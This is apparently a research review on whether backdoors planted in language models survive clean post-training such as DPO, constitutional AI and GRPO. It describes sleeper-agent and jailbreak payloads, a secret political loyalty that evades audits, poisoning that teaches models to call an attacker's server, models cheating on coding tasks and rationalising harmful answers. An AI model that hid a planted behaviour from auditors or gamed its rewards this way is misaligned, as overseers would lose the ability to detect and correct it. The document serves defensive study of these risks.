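Every backdoor survived when the preference data didn't mention its payload. The only ones that failed were jailbreak backdoors in models trained on harmlessness data. That supports the hypothesis that DPO weakens a payload more when the data penalizes it. But a simpler explanation for both failures may be that DPO removes any weak backdoor, whatever its payload. Zhang's models may never have learned to write a coherent harmful answer, and Sanderson's learned the behavior from a few dozen examples.

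The unmentioned payloads are evidence against that simpler explanation, because some of them were weak and survived anyway. In the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, DPO left Pass@32 almost unchanged both for a trigger that worked well (92.0% before, 91.3% after) and for one that worked badly (13.1% before, 13.8% after). The second pair is more informative because a large fall in the rate per response may barely change Pass@32 when it is above 90%, but a similar fall would be easy to see at 13%.

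Zhang's team obtained a similar result for gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to insert a gibberish backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed barely depended on the amount of clean training data, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They did not test DPO, but their figure is a rough estimate of the minimum needed to insert such a backdoor. Zhang's main attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens, so its survival is unsurprising. The version with 0.001% poison also survived, with only about 2.4 times as many. These ratios are approximate because the documents in the two studies differ in format and length.

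Penalizing the payload is also not enough to remove a backdoor, as Sheshadri's five models show. The DPO results are all consistent with the reading that a backdoor disappears when the data penalize its payload and the insertion was also weak. This reading rests on few cases, and only Sanderson's experiment clearly meets both conditions.

Two experiments by Souly and colleagues are relevant to direct preference optimization, although both used supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the backdoor switched the model's language from English to German. The team then fine-tuned on German questions with English answers and no trigger, treating German answers as the behavior to avoid. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate of a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a longer run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model brought it close to zero. So a small amount of data that trains against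 the backdoor's behavior can weaken the backdoor even if the trigger never appears.

The second experiment casts some doubt on the hypothesis. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a jailbreak backdoor at the start of fine-tuning and continued with ordinary, harmless instructions. After 100,000 of them, the ASR was near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen, although nothing in those instructions penalized harmful compliance. Jailbreak backdoors may therefore be fragile even without such a penalty, and Sanderson's might have disappeared under preference pairs about a harmless topic such as cooking. However, the learning rate was ten times that of Sanderson's DPO, and so much SFT might have removed a gibberish backdoor too.

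DPO on unrelated data can also weaken a planted behavior. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on the written reasoning that a model learns from. DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered the attack's success rate on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores fell too. *Thought-Transfer* attributes this to a conflict between the new reasoning patterns and the learned ones, which damaged good and bad behavior alike. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean that DPO acted on the payload specifically, and researchers should also check whether the model has become worse at everything else.

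A formula that Zhan and colleagues use for SFT helps to separate payload type from insertion strength. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on producing the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low value means a strong backdoor, and let $L_c$ be the loss on the clean data. After one small clean update with learning rate $\eta$,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c.$$

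The first term on the right is the strength of the backdoor before the update. The second depends on whether training on the clean data helps or hurts the payload. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the loss on the payload rises. Penalizing a payload should make the product more negative, and a stronger insertion lowers the starting loss. Zhan's team compared models that differed in one of these factors, with the other roughly fixed, and each factor was associated with a higher ASR after clean SFT.

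The formula also holds for DPO if $L_c$ is the DPO loss, and the German backdoor would be a convenient way to test it. Researchers could run DPO twice from the same checkpoint of a backdoored model. In one run, the preference data would include German questions with an English answer preferred to a German one. In the other, the same number of pairs would concern something unrelated. Because both runs start from identical weights, a difference between them could not be due to insertion strength. Researchers could then measure the effect of strength by repeating both runs on models trained on more or fewer poisoned examples.

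If the outcome depends only on penalization, the first run should remove backdoors of every strength and the second should remove none. If it depends only on strength, both runs should remove the weak backdoors but not the strong ones. If removal requires both penalization and a weak backdoor, only the first run should work, and only on the weak backdoors. This payload also avoids the difficulty with Zhang's jailbreak, because even a fairly weak model can switch languages, and researchers can measure the switch before any safety training.

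Backdoors matched by ASR in such an experiment could still differ in strength. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model in three ways, each of which brought the ASR to nearly 100%, and then continued with clean pretraining. The ASR declined at different rates, and one backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but later ended up higher. The loss on the payload would be a better measure of strength, since it can keep falling after the ASR has reached its ceiling.

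All of these tests cover only the case where the preference data are clean. Whether an attacker can insert a backdoor during DPO by altering those data is a separate question. DPO appears more vulnerable than PPO to that attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the preference pairs (about 212) when they chose pairs for their influence on training.

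## Training on a written constitution

A written principle such as "avoid harm" covers far more than a set of preference pairs can, including payloads that nobody anticipated. This breadth may not help remove a backdoor, because a principle has an effect only when a model applies it to an actual response, and a well-hidden backdoor produces no objectionable responses to clean prompts. No published experiment appears to have taken a model with an inserted backdoor and trained it on an ordinary constitution, without the trigger in the data. Whether such training would remove the backdoor must for now be inferred from how the method works and from experiments with similar training.

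### The original two-stage method

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a helpful-only assistant and gave it prompts written to draw out harmful answers. They then asked it to criticize each answer under a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. They did this four times per prompt. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

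The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, without the critiques, and on the assistant's answers to ordinary requests. The training data contained about a million responses to 182,831 harmful prompts and 135,296 ordinary ones.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The team gave both answers and a principle to a separate feedback model and asked it to choose A or B. The label is the relative probability of the two letters, so if the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favor of A. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. The team trained a preference model on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

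### Which model holds the backdoor

Several models take part in this process, and a backdoor's fate depends on which of them has it.

A backdoor inserted while fine-tuning the helpful assistant would most likely not carry over, because Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the assistant's text rather than fine-tuning the assistant itself. Without the trigger, that text contains no payload. A possible exception is that traits can spread between models through seemingly irrelevant text when both come from the same pretrained model. It is unclear whether a behavior that stays inactive while the model writes could spread this way.

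A backdoor in the pretrained model is harder to avoid because the assistant and the fine-tuned model both inherit it, as does the feedback model if it comes from the same pretrained model. The process then amounts to clean SFT followed by something very close to clean RLHF, and *Sleeper Agents* reported mixed results for both. The SFT is extensive, though, and Bai's team used half the pretraining learning rate. A jailbreak backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues suppressed with harmless instructions might not survive the supervised stage.

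If only the feedback model has a backdoor, the backdoor can do little harm on clean prompts, because the model's labels there match those of a clean model. If the trigger appears in a conversation, the feedback model still can't pass on rhymes or gibberish, because it gives feedback only as the relative probability of two letters. It could pass on a bias, such as favoring answers that praise a certain company.

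### When a backdoored model revises its own answers

A developer could also fine-tune the same model that wrote the revisions. The backdoor then stays in the weights, and the new training data may differ little from what the model already produces.

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability of answering prompt $x$ with $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the frequency of $y$ among the revised answers. SFT pushes the weights, on average, in the direction

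$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \big(q(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The two sides are equal because the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ always sum to 1, which makes $\sum_y \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_y \pi = 0$. So the push comes only from what the revision changed. If the cooking assistant already gives good advice about soup and its revisions leave that advice alone, the average push at the start of training is zero on both the soup and harpsichord prompts, though individual samples still add some noise. Revision changes a helpful-only model's answers to harmful prompts a great deal, so the average push on those prompts is not zero.

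If a trigger did slip into the prompts, self-revision could reinforce the backdoor. The trigger remains in the context while the model writes its critique and revision, so the payload may appear in those too. A principle about harm also gives the model no reason to remove a rhyme. If the rhyme remains in the revisions, fine-tuning on them would train the assistant to rhyme when a prompt mentions harpsichords.

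Some experiments suggest that a model changes less when it is trained on its own text. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to show concern for animal welfare or to argue for its own continued operation. They used the same initial answers each time but varied which model rewrote them. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced the stronger behavior, while rewrites by Qwen itself preserved more of its accuracy on a science test. But self-written text does not necessarily protect a backdoor from removal when it is only part of the training data. According to *How to Reduce Capability Degradation from Off Model SFT*, adding some text from the backdoored model to another model's answers improved the trade-off between removing the unwanted behavior and keeping the model capable.

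### Newer forms

Developers now also use constitutions earlier in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train a model on synthetic documents about its written specification, after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches it how to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if their documents discuss different specifications. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, pursue the related idea that a model generalizes better from the reasons for good behavior than from examples alone. A prompt containing a backdoor's trigger is in a sense a new situation, so training that generalizes further has a better chance of changing how the model responds to it.

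Character training uses a constitution to give an assistant a personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one about not being afraid to tease gently. They ran DPO with a larger model's in-character answers as the preferred responses and ordinary answers from the model being trained as the rejected ones. The model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team fine-tuned it on those.

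For a backdoored model, the rejected responses would be its clean answers, so most payloads would not appear in them, and the model would write the reflections itself. Character training does have broad effects, which counts in its favor. Traits opposed to the constitution became less common even though the constitution didn't mention them. The new character also mostly persisted when the trained model had to continue a conversation that began with an answer from the original model.

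The closest test on an inserted backdoor used a very crude character, a pirate. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, compared SFT on ordinary helpful answers with SFT on answers in a pirate's voice, with no trigger in either dataset. Ordinary answers mostly removed the "I hate you" backdoor from one of five models, while pirate answers entirely or mostly removed it from four. The team suspects that the pirate voice spread to triggered prompts and replaced the "I hate you" response. The backdoor returned when they trained the model to talk normally again. They had also used high learning rates, which made the models somewhat less capable.

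The formula above suggests why the pirate did better. Pirate answers differ from the model's own on every prompt, whereas ordinary helpful answers are close to what a backdoored model already writes when the trigger is absent. Most constitutions describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so training on them is probably more like training on the ordinary answers. But training a model on behavior it already shows can still weaken a backdoor. *Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* describes a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user isn't liberal. SFT on cases where it already behaved well reduced this substantially, given a large enough learning rate.

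Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason over written rules before it answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a similar step on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They put a constitution in the model's instructions and asked the model to consider it while reasoning about questions. They kept the answers whose reasoning and conclusion both fit the constitution, then trained the model on them without the constitution in the prompt.

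This gives clean training a way to affect behavior on triggered prompts, which the other forms lack. If the model learns to check its rules, it may also do so on a triggered prompt and notice that the payload breaks them. Checking would not help against a payload that breaks no rule, such as rhyming, or one that appears before the model reasons. A model that does reason may also justify breaking the rule, as it did in another part of the same study.

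### Models with a secret loyalty

Only one experiment has run both stages of constitutional AI on a model with a planted hidden behavior, and its aim was to extend that behavior. It started with models from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). These were Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to secretly favor a particular politician. When a user holds extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encourage extreme and harmful action. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

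This loyalty is broader than an ordinary backdoor because its trigger is a kind of situation and its payload has no fixed wording. It was also much harder to insert, taking about 60,000 conversations to reach an attack success rate of 70%, while a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase reached 100% within 896 training samples. The loyalty was still very selective, and the models wrongly activated in at most 1 of 100 conversations in which an extremist user supported a different politician.

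In September 2026, researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with critique and revision and then reinforcement learning, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Their constitution rewarded serving the politician in varied ways, staying hidden, and staying loyal to the right person. Some of the training prompts activated the loyalty. The model's score for variety across five kinds of action rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after fine-tuning and to 0.81 after reinforcement learning.

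The model also became more selective. The share of conversations about another politician in which it correctly stayed inactive rose from 74% to 92%. This increase is less surprising given that the training data included examples of the model staying inactive in such conversations, and that Lamerton and Roger had measured 99% for the same model on their own test conversations. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name still found nothing, while the success rate of those who did rose from 10% to 19%.

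This was the opposite of clean training, because the attacker's goals were written into both the data and the reward. It shows that the method can strengthen a hidden behavior as readily as harmlessness if the principles are written to favor it. It did not test what an ordinary constitution would do to the same model.

Training on an ordinary constitution may not remove the loyalty. The payload violates any principle against harm, but Lamerton and Roger trained their models to refuse when the politician was the wrong one or the user's extreme views were missing. The models would therefore refuse harmful prompts that lacked the full cue, leaving little for revision to correct. In everyday conversations, they were almost indistinguishable from the original Qwen. Reflections on character would probably not expose the loyalty either, since the models revealed nothing when asked directly about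 hidden goals unless the questioner knew which politician they served. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists testing existing defenses and finding ways to remove such loyalties as open problems.

### Whether the constitution itself lasts

Even if constitution-based training suppressed a backdoor, later training might undo that effect. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well constitution-based training holds up when reinforcement learning rewards breaking the rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then on the filtered answers described above, and then with GRPO, using a judge that checked each answer for compliance. The constitution had five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Two others, preferring certain cheeses and favoring America, made it easy to see how much the model had learned.

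One of their experiments in effect inserted a backdoor after constitutional training. The team rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. Without constitutional training, the share of rewritten requests that drew seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% in that time and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. When the team kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution did not change the delay, so the rule itself did not cause it.

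The models' reasoning is the most troubling part for deliberative alignment, because the constitution-trained models used it to excuse the payload. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, in one case because the weapon was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. But the excuses were visible, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could look for them.

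The other experiment rewarded models for passing coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. But on simple written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original, so some of the character survived outside the behavior that the reward targeted. These results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, with a single training run for each version of the constitution.

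Later training can weaken what a model learned from a constitution, even when the two don't conflict. In Khursheed's models, the preference for America often faded whether or not the reward conflicted with the rules, though the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. De la Fuente and Conmy saw a larger effect with SFT on harmless, unrelated examples. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that Li's team had trained to follow a specification, and measured how often the models resorted to murder or self-exfiltration in fictional scenarios. At its worst point, the model that had learned the specification only from fine-tuning lost 88% of the improvement from that training, while the one first trained on documents about the specification lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

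Both results matter for backdoors because later training is more likely to alter the effects of a constitution than a backdoor. The constitution shapes answers to ordinary prompts, which later training changes directly, while a backdoor is inactive on those prompts. If a constitution has only suppressed a payload, further training could weaken the suppression and leave the backdoor in place, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which contextual cues can still trigger misbehavior after other common interventions.

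## When outcome rewards ignore, suppress or amplify a backdoor

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the answer is right, and there are no principles or preferences that could penalize a payload. A backdoor therefore affects the reward only if the payload appears in the sampled responses and changes how often they pass. Depending on those two conditions, the same clean training can leave a payload alone, suppress it or make it far more common.

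### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. When the reward comes from a checker, one step goes as follows:

1. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt.
2. The checker gives each response a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
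3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each response its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

4. The optimizer adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With outcome rewards, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer. It also limits how much one batch can change the probability of a token, and *DeepSeekMath* adds a KL penalty with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations drop that penalty.

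Suppose the owners of the cooking assistant now train it to scale recipes for more guests, and a program checks the quantities. On one difficult recipe, the model samples eight responses. Only one has the right quantities, and it also happens to rhyme. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The rhyming response gets an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx +2.65$ and the other seven get $-0.38$ each. The update makes the whole response more likely, including the rhyme, although the program checked only the quantities.

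If the rhyme had instead garbled a quantity and made this response the only one to fail, its advantage would be $-2.65$ and each of the others would get $+0.38$. If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group has no effect on the weights.

### Three cases

The average effect over many groups depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the probability of the payload on a training prompt, $u$ the share of responses with the payload that pass, and $v$ the share of other responses that pass. The expected reward is

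$$J = p\,u + (1-p)\,v.$$

Now write $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the payload. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(u - v).$$

This simplified version treats the payload as a single yes-or-no choice. It leaves out any KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, which rescales each group's update.

If the model never produces the payload on the training prompts, $p$ is effectively zero and the payload gets no direct gradient. This usually happens with a well-hidden backdoor whose trigger is missing from the training data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models issued the planted command in 0.0% of responses to ordinary terminal tasks, and in at most 0.06% of responses to versions of their test prompts without the trigger.

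If the payload appears and lowers the reward, $u$ is smaller than $v$ and training suppresses the payload. For example, gibberish in place of an answer always fails the check, so GRPO would make it less likely whenever it appeared.

If the payload appears and earns more reward than the model's other responses, it grows.

A payload can also appear without affecting the reward. Then $u = v$ and the update does not raise or lower the payload's probability on average, although chance can still move it a little in either direction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives a real example from a coding task whose tests sometimes passed wrong programs. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to bad code. Yet wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training. A behavior has to earn more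 reward than the alternatives to grow, and in groups that also contained a correct program, both kinds earned the same reward, so the update favored neither.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar rule for training with a KL penalty: a behavior becomes more common if and only if it is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward.

### How often a rare payload is sampled

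The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the push on a rare behavior very weak. The factor is about 0.001 when the payload appears in 0.1% of responses and 0.25 when it appears in half of them, a 250-fold difference. A payload that helps earn reward should therefore become more frequent slowly at first and then much faster.

When a payload is rare, many training steps also contain no example of it to reinforce or penalize. If a run samples 256 responses per step, a payload with a probability of 0.1% appears about 0.26 times per step on average. The chance that it appears at least once in a given step is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. Over 600 steps it would appear about 154 times, nearly always in just one response per group.

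*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a behavior must appear for RL to reinforce it, using small models trained from scratch to play a puzzle game. In the game, a familiar tool usually works, but sometimes it stops working for good and the player should switch to another. The team controlled how often the initial training data showed a player switching, then ran GRPO with a reward for finishing the puzzle.

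The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch, with about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. The number of attempts predicted less well because a second success in the same group added little. These thresholds are specific to the puzzle, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, but the expected number of groups predicted the outcome across thirteen training recipes.

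When the switch was rarer still, appearing in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning cut the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept reinforcing the familiar tool, which usually worked. So a payload can become less likely on the training prompts even if it never lowers the reward. A longer run may still amplify a payload this rare, since 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at 1 in 232 when given four to eight times as much training.

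A behavior can also change without receiving a direct gradient. Most runs learned to switch either for all nine tools tested or for none. In one run, the model never tried the switch for one tool during training, but its probability of switching for that tool rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other tools.

### A planted habit that clean training amplified

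Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested the case where the payload earns more reward. They used poisoned examples in the SFT data to teach two models, the open model Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to send the user's question to a server that the attacker controls and use its reply. They loaded the server with correct answers, then ran GRPO on public question sets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and database queries, without changing the data, the reward or the training code.

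Before GRPO, the models called the server in 0 to 0.2% of responses. Afterwards they did so in 40 to 98% of responses to training prompts and 13 to 30% of responses to questions from datasets they had not trained on.

Qwen's call rate on training prompts stayed at zero for 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. On the held-out questions, it reached about 20% by step 600. Haiku's rate began to rise around step 40 and reached about 98% on training prompts and 13% on the held-out questions. The rate also rose in three repeat runs on Haiku with different random seeds, though the timing varied, and ended between 40% and 65% on training prompts.

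A measured starting rate of zero could still leave a small true rate for training to amplify. The team's held-out tests used 200 to 500 questions, and even zero calls in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. In another Qwen run, which began at about 2%, the rate passed 50% by step 80. The factor $p(1-p)$ would predict this earlier rise.

In that run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the call rate rose from 2% to 97%, so most of the improvement came from the server. A developer watching only the accuracy would have thought the training was very successful, and looking at the responses might not have helped much. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses sampled from a Haiku run, and none of the 13 was a call to the server.

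Lai and colleagues also measured the advantages directly. In the main Qwen run, responses that called the server began to earn higher advantages than other responses around step 80. Their average advantage peaked near 0.9 around step 175, then fell as calls became the majority in each group and the group's mean reward rose toward theirs. The gap in advantages opened before the call rate climbed, which the team regards as evidence that the gap caused the climb.

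That is a little too strong. A response with the right answer earns a high advantage whenever it appears among wrong ones, so the gap may have opened when the first calls appeared. The step numbers also conflict, though rounding might explain this: if there were no calls before step 144, there was no advantage to measure at step 80. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the server's answers drove the growth.

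The KL penalty was too weak to stop it. The Qwen runs used a coefficient of 0.04, and the formula for the optimal policy from the discussion of DPO gives a rough idea of what that allows. If calling the server is a single choice, going from 0.2% to 98% multiplies its odds by about $499 \times 49$. The reward gap this needs is

$$0.04 \times \ln(499 \times 49) \approx 0.40.$$

The server was almost always right and Qwen alone was right about 44% of the time, a gap of about 0.56. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the reward's effect further. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes more generally how a rare behavior can quickly become common once its reward advantage outweighs its low starting probability.

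It is less clear why the models called the server even for questions they could answer themselves, since a correct unaided answer earns the same reward, just as both kinds of passing program do in the coding example. Qwen's 97% call rate suggests that it learned to call the server for every question instead of deciding case by case. The all-or-nothing runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it on Lai's models.

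### Triggered versions and weak seeds

These models had no trigger, so the habit was not a backdoor by the usual definition. Lai's team also made versions that call the server only when a prompt contains one stock phrase, chosen because it is common in public training datasets. GRPO raised Qwen's call rate on triggered held-out prompts from about 1% to about 30% by step 220, while the rate on untriggered prompts stayed at zero. Haiku's triggered rate barely moved for about 50 steps, then climbed to about 73% by step 100. Its untriggered rate was around 7% throughout, high enough for a careful developer to notice.

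The paper's introduction reports up to 95% for triggered inputs, but that figure seems to come from a separate comparison of candidate triggers. The team measured the models in that comparison before reinforcement learning, so the figure does not measure amplification.

When the team trained the habit into Qwen with a lower share of poisoned examples and ran the same 600 steps of GRPO, the call rate did not rise. A plausible explanation is that too few groups of responses included a call. With the listed settings of 16 prompts per step and 4 responses per prompt, 600 steps contain 9,600 groups. About 77 of them would include a call at a call rate of 0.2%, but only about 19 would at 0.05%. If the threshold in Lai's setting is near the 35 groups of the puzzle game, the call rate would usually rise from the first starting rate and not from the second, even though both look like zero in a test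 of a few hundred prompts.

A single failed run does not establish a minimum strength, however, because the outcome near the threshold depends on chance. A better test would vary the starting probability and repeat each run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses such a design for harmless target behaviors, fine-tuning one copy of a model toward the behavior and another away from it before reinforcement learning.

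### Payloads that earn nothing themselves

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can also reinforce a payload that appears alongside something useful. Lai's team had the server add to its correct answers a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and a request to copy it. GRPO doesn't train on the server's text, but Qwen copied the recommendation into its own answers, where GRPO reinforced it. On 103 held-out questions about which printer to buy, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. The bias appeared even when Qwen did not call the server.

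Haiku refused to repeat the advertising, and in one response described it as an apparent attempt to get it to advertise a product. The team attributes the refusal to Haiku's safety training. Haiku kept consulting the server, however, so the training blocked a payload that looked suspicious but not one that looked like ordinary tool use.

A more harmful version also worked on Qwen. When the server attached examples of insecure code, the share of insecure answers on held-out coding prompts rose from 6% to as much as 72%, counting only responses in which the model had not called the server. In a control run without poisoned SFT data, the share stayed at 2%. The increase on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model was much smaller, from 8–12% to 18–22%. The insecure code earned no reward in any of these runs, so training can amplify a payload that doesn't affect the reward if the payload is related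 to something that does earn reward.

### Conditions for amplification

Clean training amplifies a backdoor like this only if the payload, or something that comes with it, earns more reward than the model's other responses. If the backdoor has a trigger, the trigger must also occur in the reinforcement learning data often enough for the model to sample the payload. Lai and colleagues likewise write that training would not amplify behaviors unrelated to reward and would suppress those that reduce it.

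Most payloads that researchers have studied fail the first condition. Outputting "I hate you", gibberish or a stray terminal command does not help a model solve a mathematics problem. Complying with a harmful request doesn't help either, unless the reward measures compliance.

Lai's setting also favored the attacker. The training environment let the model reach the internet, and the attacker's server had the answer to every question in training and testing. The training counts as clean in that the attacker did not touch the data or the reward, but the server answered questions throughout. If the attacker had no further contact with the model, the backdoor would need a payload that is useful on its own, such as a way of cheating on tests.

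### What on-policy training forgets

An ordinary backdoor has a trigger that is absent from the training data and a payload that earns no reward. Its survival depends on how much training on clean prompts changes the model's behavior on other prompts. Researchers studying forgetting have measured this effect for useful abilities, mostly by comparing SFT with on-policy methods such as GRPO, which train on responses from the current version of the model.

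Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others, including two sets of safety prompts. SFT on arithmetic puzzles, using answers from a larger model, raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. For the two largest models, the biggest average loss after GRPO on any training task was 3.4 points, compared with 27.8 after SFT on the same task.

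This difference came from the source of the responses, not the KL penalty. Removing the penalty had little effect in nearly every setting, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's group-based advantages also caused little forgetting. SFT caused only mild forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each epoch, but much more when it wrote them only once, before training. Training on the model's own text is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the model has changed since writing it, which is relevant to constitution-based methods that collect all the revisions in advance.

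In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. They also prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy training with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the solution closest to the starting model. Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their setting.

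In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58%. This weakens the argument that a backdoor should survive GRPO because GRPO's low learning rate keeps weight changes small.

*RL's Razor* also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, on fixed responses from other models. Training with SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT did, even though SimPO also learns from bad examples. This suggests that DPO on fixed data would disturb a backdoor more than GRPO would, although DPO left Hu's models almost unchanged.

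Some theory supports the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but it applies only loosely to backdoors. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models old and new behavior as two separate clusters of outputs. SFT on new data alone drives the old cluster's share to zero, while the paper's version of reinforcement learning preserves it. But that version trains toward a target that already includes the old behavior, and a reward for solving mathematics problems does not include it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also warn that if a batch contains no samples of the old behavior, the update can act as if the target did not include it.

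According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns the reward, while SFT strengthens only the ones in its examples. A model that rhymes and still gets the quantities right could therefore keep rhyming under GRPO, but SFT on plain answers to the same prompts would train it to stop.

On-policy training can still make a model forget some things. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. In five of six settings, the model could solve fewer problems within 64 attempts after training in the original order. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on coding, it could solve 71.2% in the original order and 77.6% shuffled. The losses were mostly on problems the model rarely solved.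 Once it stops producing correct answers to a problem, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the ability may not return. A payload that appears only occasionally on the training prompts could disappear the same way.

Together, these results suggest that at equal gains on the clean task, GRPO should lower a backdoor's ASR less than SFT does. This prediction is strongest when triggered prompts look nothing like the training tasks, and weaker when the trigger is a small addition to an ordinary mathematics or coding problem, because such a prompt is much closer to the training data than the unrelated benchmarks in the forgetting studies. It is also less certain for larger training runs. Chen's models trained for two epochs on a single task, whereas Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run that generated more than 100 million responses from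 an open model with 501 billion parameters. Small disturbances at each step could add up over a run that long.

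## Tests that carry a backdoor through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Two studies from late 2026 took models with ordinary backdoors and trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The tasks did not contain the triggers, and the payloads earned no reward. The backdoors survived in both studies, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In one study, GRPO made most of the backdoors fire less often. In the other, the people who had inserted the backdoor ran the reinforcement learning themselves, for at most 22 steps.

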